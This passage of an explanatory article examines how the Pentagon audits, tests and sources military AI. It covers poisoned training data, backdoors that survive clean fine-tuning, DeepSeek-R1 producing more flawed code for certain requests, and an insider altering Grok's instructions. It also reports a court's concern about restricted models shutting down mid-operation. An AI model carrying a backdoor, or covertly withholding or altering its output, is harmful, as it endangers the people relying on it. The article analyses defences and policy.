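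The CDAO has since announced a clean result from an independent examination of the War Data Platform, which is taking over part of Advana's work. That examination covered controls over financial reporting from November 2025 to June 2026. The inspector general had left financial sources out of the Advana audit because accounting firms already check them. The two results can therefore both be right, and the clean one offers little assurance about images, intelligence or supply records.

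### Fewer testers and a secret report on Maven

The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. It issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), from another Pentagon office, gives advice on testing at earlier stages. Three months after the guidebook came out, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30.

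Hegseth expected the change to save $300 million a year and said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

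The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, as Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported. That drop overstates the effect of the cuts, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled others. More worryingly, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route. GAO found a risk of undetected faults but didn't confirm any case of troops receiving a faulty weapon because of the cuts.

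The effect on AI is harder to judge. Hegseth's reorganisation eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies but created units for cyber and space, which hired faster than most of the office. Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, but DOT&E may now be better prepared to find a stolen password than a poisoned model.

Auditors have also had trouble establishing what AI the Pentagon owns. In 2022 GAO counted at least 685 projects, excluding classified ones, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) it urged the department to improve its inventory. A year later GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. In November 2024 the inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* governance (2024) reported that the office was late with both its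 AI policy and its plan for carrying out the AI strategy. An armed force can't look up which models used a poisoned dataset if it has no full list of its models.

The audit that would reveal most about targeting is classified. The inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists it as a February 2026 evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses Maven. It is dated 18 days before the strike on Minab, but outsiders can't tell whether it examined old database entries. The follow-up evaluation, which began in June, will check whether officials have acted on the audit's recommendations.

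### Recording the origin of everything

Proposals for trusted data vary widely in strictness. The mildest would let an armed force use any data it likes, as long as it keeps a provenance record for each item and notes which models were trained on it. This would help investigators clean up after poisoned data is discovered, but it wouldn't keep such data out of training.

The Advana case supports this proposal but also suggests how it could fail. Seventy-eight systems joined this major repository without an agreement, so many smaller collections probably have worse records. But the same overworked staff who didn't follow the old rule would have to follow the new one. If they have to fill in a form for every dataset, they may copy the last form, producing records that look complete but contain very little useful information.

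The strongest reason for caution is that a tidy history beside a target may give an analyst false confidence, so that they stop asking whether the target is still there. A fuller history wouldn't have corrected the outdated entry for the school at Minab.

Supporters can reply that software, rather than staff, should make most of the records, as a camera does when it digitally signs a photo. They can also add age limits to catch old entries. With these changes, this version costs little and discards no data.

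### Buying only from certified suppliers

A stricter version lets developers buy data and models only from suppliers that an armed force has approved. A 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues for a similar approach, in which developers buy from trusted vendors or collect the data themselves, avoid sharing datasets between projects, and hide their sources from the enemy. The article acknowledges that this is expensive, but compares it with construction and retail, where firms accept controlling their inputs as a normal expense.

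Some of the article's evidence is weaker than its advice. It presents a turtle that Google's software mistook for a rifle as a real-world case of data poisoning. But researchers caused that error by changing the turtle's surface, not the training data, so buying from a better vendor wouldn't have prevented it.

The number of suppliers matters as well as their quality. Suppose each one has a 1 per cent chance per year of an intrusion that nobody notices. With *n* independent suppliers, the chance of at least one such intrusion is

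1 − 0.99^*n*.

If each supplier independently has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 39 per cent with 50 suppliers and 10 per cent with ten. A short list of approved firms is therefore safer in one respect. But each firm would supply more systems, so a single intrusion could do far more damage, and an enemy would know which ten companies to attack.

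Certifiers also tend to examine a company's offices, passwords and networks, not the millions of files it sells. A certificate issued to Mercor a month before the LiteLLM attack might have been accurate, but it wouldn't have prevented the theft of Mercor's data.

Defenders of certification make a decent argument that it gives the buyer rights. A contract can oblige the supplier to report an intrusion, open its records to inspectors and pay for retraining. Without such terms, the Pentagon may learn of a theft from news reports. Officials already find these contracts difficult. When GAO interviewed people at the Pentagon and four other agencies about buying AI, they named problems that included protecting government data and testing systems early and continuously.

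The most serious drawback of relying only on trusted data is lost capability. Small firms and university laboratories often can't afford certification, and the open models that many developers start from have no supplier in the usual sense. Liezenga and colleagues write that building military detectors without pretrained models or open datasets is extremely time-consuming and "sometimes outright impossible". Banning such material to protect against an attack that may never happen could leave an army with a weaker detector that makes more mistakes every day.

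### Building separate military models

The most demanding proposal is to keep commercial foundation models out of military systems. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argue that this may be necessary for intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that building military AI on commercial models creates two problems. Commercial models learn from enormous amounts of web text and pictures that nobody has fully checked, so an armed force that builds on them takes on every weakness in that data, and every attack that works on the public version may also work on the military one. The data also contains personal information about millions of people, which can help any government with a copy of the model find and follow them. Classified networks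 and usage policies don't solve either problem, because the model learned from the data before the armed force received it. They conclude that military models may have to be separate from commercial ones, and that personal data should stay out of commercial models.

Relying only on trusted data would make it hard to gather enough text to train a large language model. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. About 3 million people work for the Pentagon. If each of them wrote 1,000 words every working day, they would produce roughly 1 trillion tokens a year and need about 15 years to match Llama 3's training data. Much of that text would be near-identical emails and forms. Some would also be secret, and a model trained on secrets might repeat them to staff who aren't allowed to see them.

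Text from inside an armed force isn't necessarily safe. Anyone with an account could add to it, including a recruited insider, and reviewers might check it less closely because it comes from an official source.

Image detectors need far less data. At ten seconds a picture, labelling a separate set of a million images for each of ten projects would take about 28,000 hours, or some 14 people working for a year. The main obstacle is getting the right pictures. An army can photograph its own tanks whenever it wants, but it may have only a few dozen pictures of a new enemy launcher, most of them from the same angle. Pictures from its own training grounds can't easily replace the Ukrainian footage of vehicles under nets, in mud and half hidden by trees.

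A controlled dataset may also go stale, because approved collectors, annotators and reviewers must handle each new batch before anyone can train on it. An enemy can change its camouflage in a week. A detector trained only on last year's approved pictures would be harder to poison, but a new camouflage net would fool it more easily.

Khlaaf and colleagues have a good reply to the point about quantity, which is that a targeting system doesn't need to write poems or pass law exams. A smaller model that does one job can manage with less data and has fewer possible behaviours to test. Their proposal is strongest for narrow tasks where a mistake could kill people, such as identifying launchers. It is much weaker for GenAI.mil, which appeals because one assistant can summarise a regulation, draft a contract and explain a spreadsheet.

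A middle course is to fine-tune a public model on controlled data. This saves most of the cost, and many buyers might settle on it, but it doesn't provide the separation that Khlaaf and colleagues want. Several of the backdoor experiments, including those on the shop agent, showed that hidden behaviour can survive clean fine-tuning.

### Whether a Chinese model is a dangerous one

Since an armed force can rarely inspect a supplier's training data, it may judge the supplier by its nationality instead. The fiscal 2026 act bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI made by DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, and certain other companies linked to China and other adversaries. Officials can grant exceptions for purposes such as research. Section 1512 ordered the Pentagon to report on the risks of models from "foreign countries of concern".

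The best argument for such bans is that a hostile state may have power over the supplier. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse a request to plant a backdoor. Its engineers know the model fully and could insert one during training without having to evade security. Backdoors are hard to find in large models, so a buyer who waits for proof before excluding a supplier may not get it until the backdoor is used in a war.

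In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe security flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but 27 per cent of the time when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. Such flaws could harm a military programmer whatever their cause, but CrowdStrike thought a deliberate backdoor unlikely. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line had accidentally damaged its other behaviour.

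A ban on Chinese models offers much less protection against bad data in American ones. The data monoculture Staheli describes is an American problem, and any foreign intelligence service can publish text that American developers collect. An American firm may also build a product on an openly available Chinese model and sell it under its own name. Buyers can't enforce the ban against such a product unless they get a component list that names the original model.

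American ownership doesn't prevent insider tampering either. In May 2025 someone at xAI, Grok's developer, changed the chatbot's standing instructions without permission, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company acknowledged the change and promised new checks. Fifteen months later the Pentagon added a government version of Grok to GenAI.mil. The change didn't affect the model's training data, and xAI may well have fixed the weakness, but an intruder with the same access could have made a change that was harder to notice.

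The ban on DeepSeek is still defensible as a rule about who can order a supplier to cheat. The Pentagon loses little by it as long as American companies sell stronger models. A small ally without its own AI industry would have a harder choice, because every large model it could buy would come from a company under another government's authority.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's most important exclusion so far is of an American company, Anthropic. The military was already using its model, Claude, in operations when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand over its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US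 Work in AI Feud* (2026). The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

The courts seem to contradict each other because the Pentagon issued two designations under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found a designation unlawful. She wrote that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which didn't fit a genuine fear that the company was "a saboteur who would poison its software", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A few days later, a senior official confirmed that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

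On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon was punishing the company for its views on AI safety. Anthropic said it disagreed and might ask the full court to review the decision.

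Hegseth's worry is legitimate for a military buyer. A commander who relies on a model needs to know it will answer, and a supplier that controls updates and sets conditions could interrupt service during a war. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the judges at a hearing in May suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor might be reason enough for the label. Anthropic can reply that it stated its limits openly, which a saboteur would not do, and that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else.

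In security terms, the majority's concern is about availability, while poisoning is mainly a threat to integrity. A supplier's terms don't indicate whether its data is clean or its model is poisoned. The government's own description of the ban shows that it has little to do with poisoning. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue there wouldn't stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military national security system. If officials had feared hidden sabotage, they would have wanted to stop that use early on.

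A buyer can still learn about a supplier's data from some of its conduct, such as how quickly it reports intrusions, whether it signs its models and whether it lets inspectors see its training records. By that standard, the Pentagon would also want to ask Anthropic about the outside software through which Cathedral got into the company's business systems, and it would ask the same questions of the companies on GenAI.mil.

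### The argument from speed

Hegseth's general argument against slow checks is that delay also harms people. Troops who wait two years for a perfect drone may have to fight without one, while a rival gains experience and improves its models. In November 2025 Hegseth said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning it would accept more mistakes when buying weapons so that troops would face less danger in war.

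The argument is sound for many ordinary faults, which users report and developers fix. It works badly for a backdoor, because nobody notices it until the enemy uses it. The risk the Pentagon accepted when it bought the system would then become an operational risk. The timetables are also hard to reconcile. SABER gives its red team nine months to attack one drone, but Hegseth's strategy calls for new commercial models to be in service within 30 days.

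Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what the system does. Let *p* be the chance that it has a serious hidden fault, *c* the share of such faults that an extra check would catch, *H* the harm if one gets through, *b* the benefit of having the system for a month and *t* the delay in months. The check is worth the wait if

*p* × *c* × *H* > *b* × *t*.

If *p* is 2 per cent, *c* is 50 per cent and the check takes three months, the check is worthwhile only if the harm would be more than 300 times the monthly benefit, *b*. The harm from a wrong summary of a travel regulation would be far smaller than that, but the harm from a targeting system that strikes a school, or ignores an enemy's launchers on the first day of a war, could easily exceed it. In wartime *b* also rises, because troops need the system immediately, so a check that made sense in peacetime may no longer be worth the delay.

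The formula leaves out harm that builds up as more people use a system. In *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, Cody (2026) worries less about sabotage than about millions of staff getting used to pasting documents into a chatbot. Each additional user also gives an enemy another password to steal. Cody says GenAI.mil has not had a serious breach yet, but these risks are a reason to expand access more slowly even if no model has been tampered with.

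The comparison with a faster rival can also mislead, because China's developers have data checks too. Under a national standard for public chatbots, companies should sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the sample is illegal or harmful content, much of which Beijing defines politically. The standard doesn't cover the armed forces, but it suggests that checking data hasn't stopped Chinese companies from nearly catching up with American ones.

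Some checks cause little delay. A computer can verify signatures on a new dataset overnight, so an armed force could automate that step. A contract for data rights may take months, but the force could negotiate it before it needs the data. It could also let staff use a new model for routine paperwork while testers spend longer on the version meant for targeting. Good records might even help the force act faster in a crisis. If analysts find a poisoned dataset during a war, complete records would let the force switch off only the models that used it. Without them, it would have to suspend all its models or keep using some that may be compromised.
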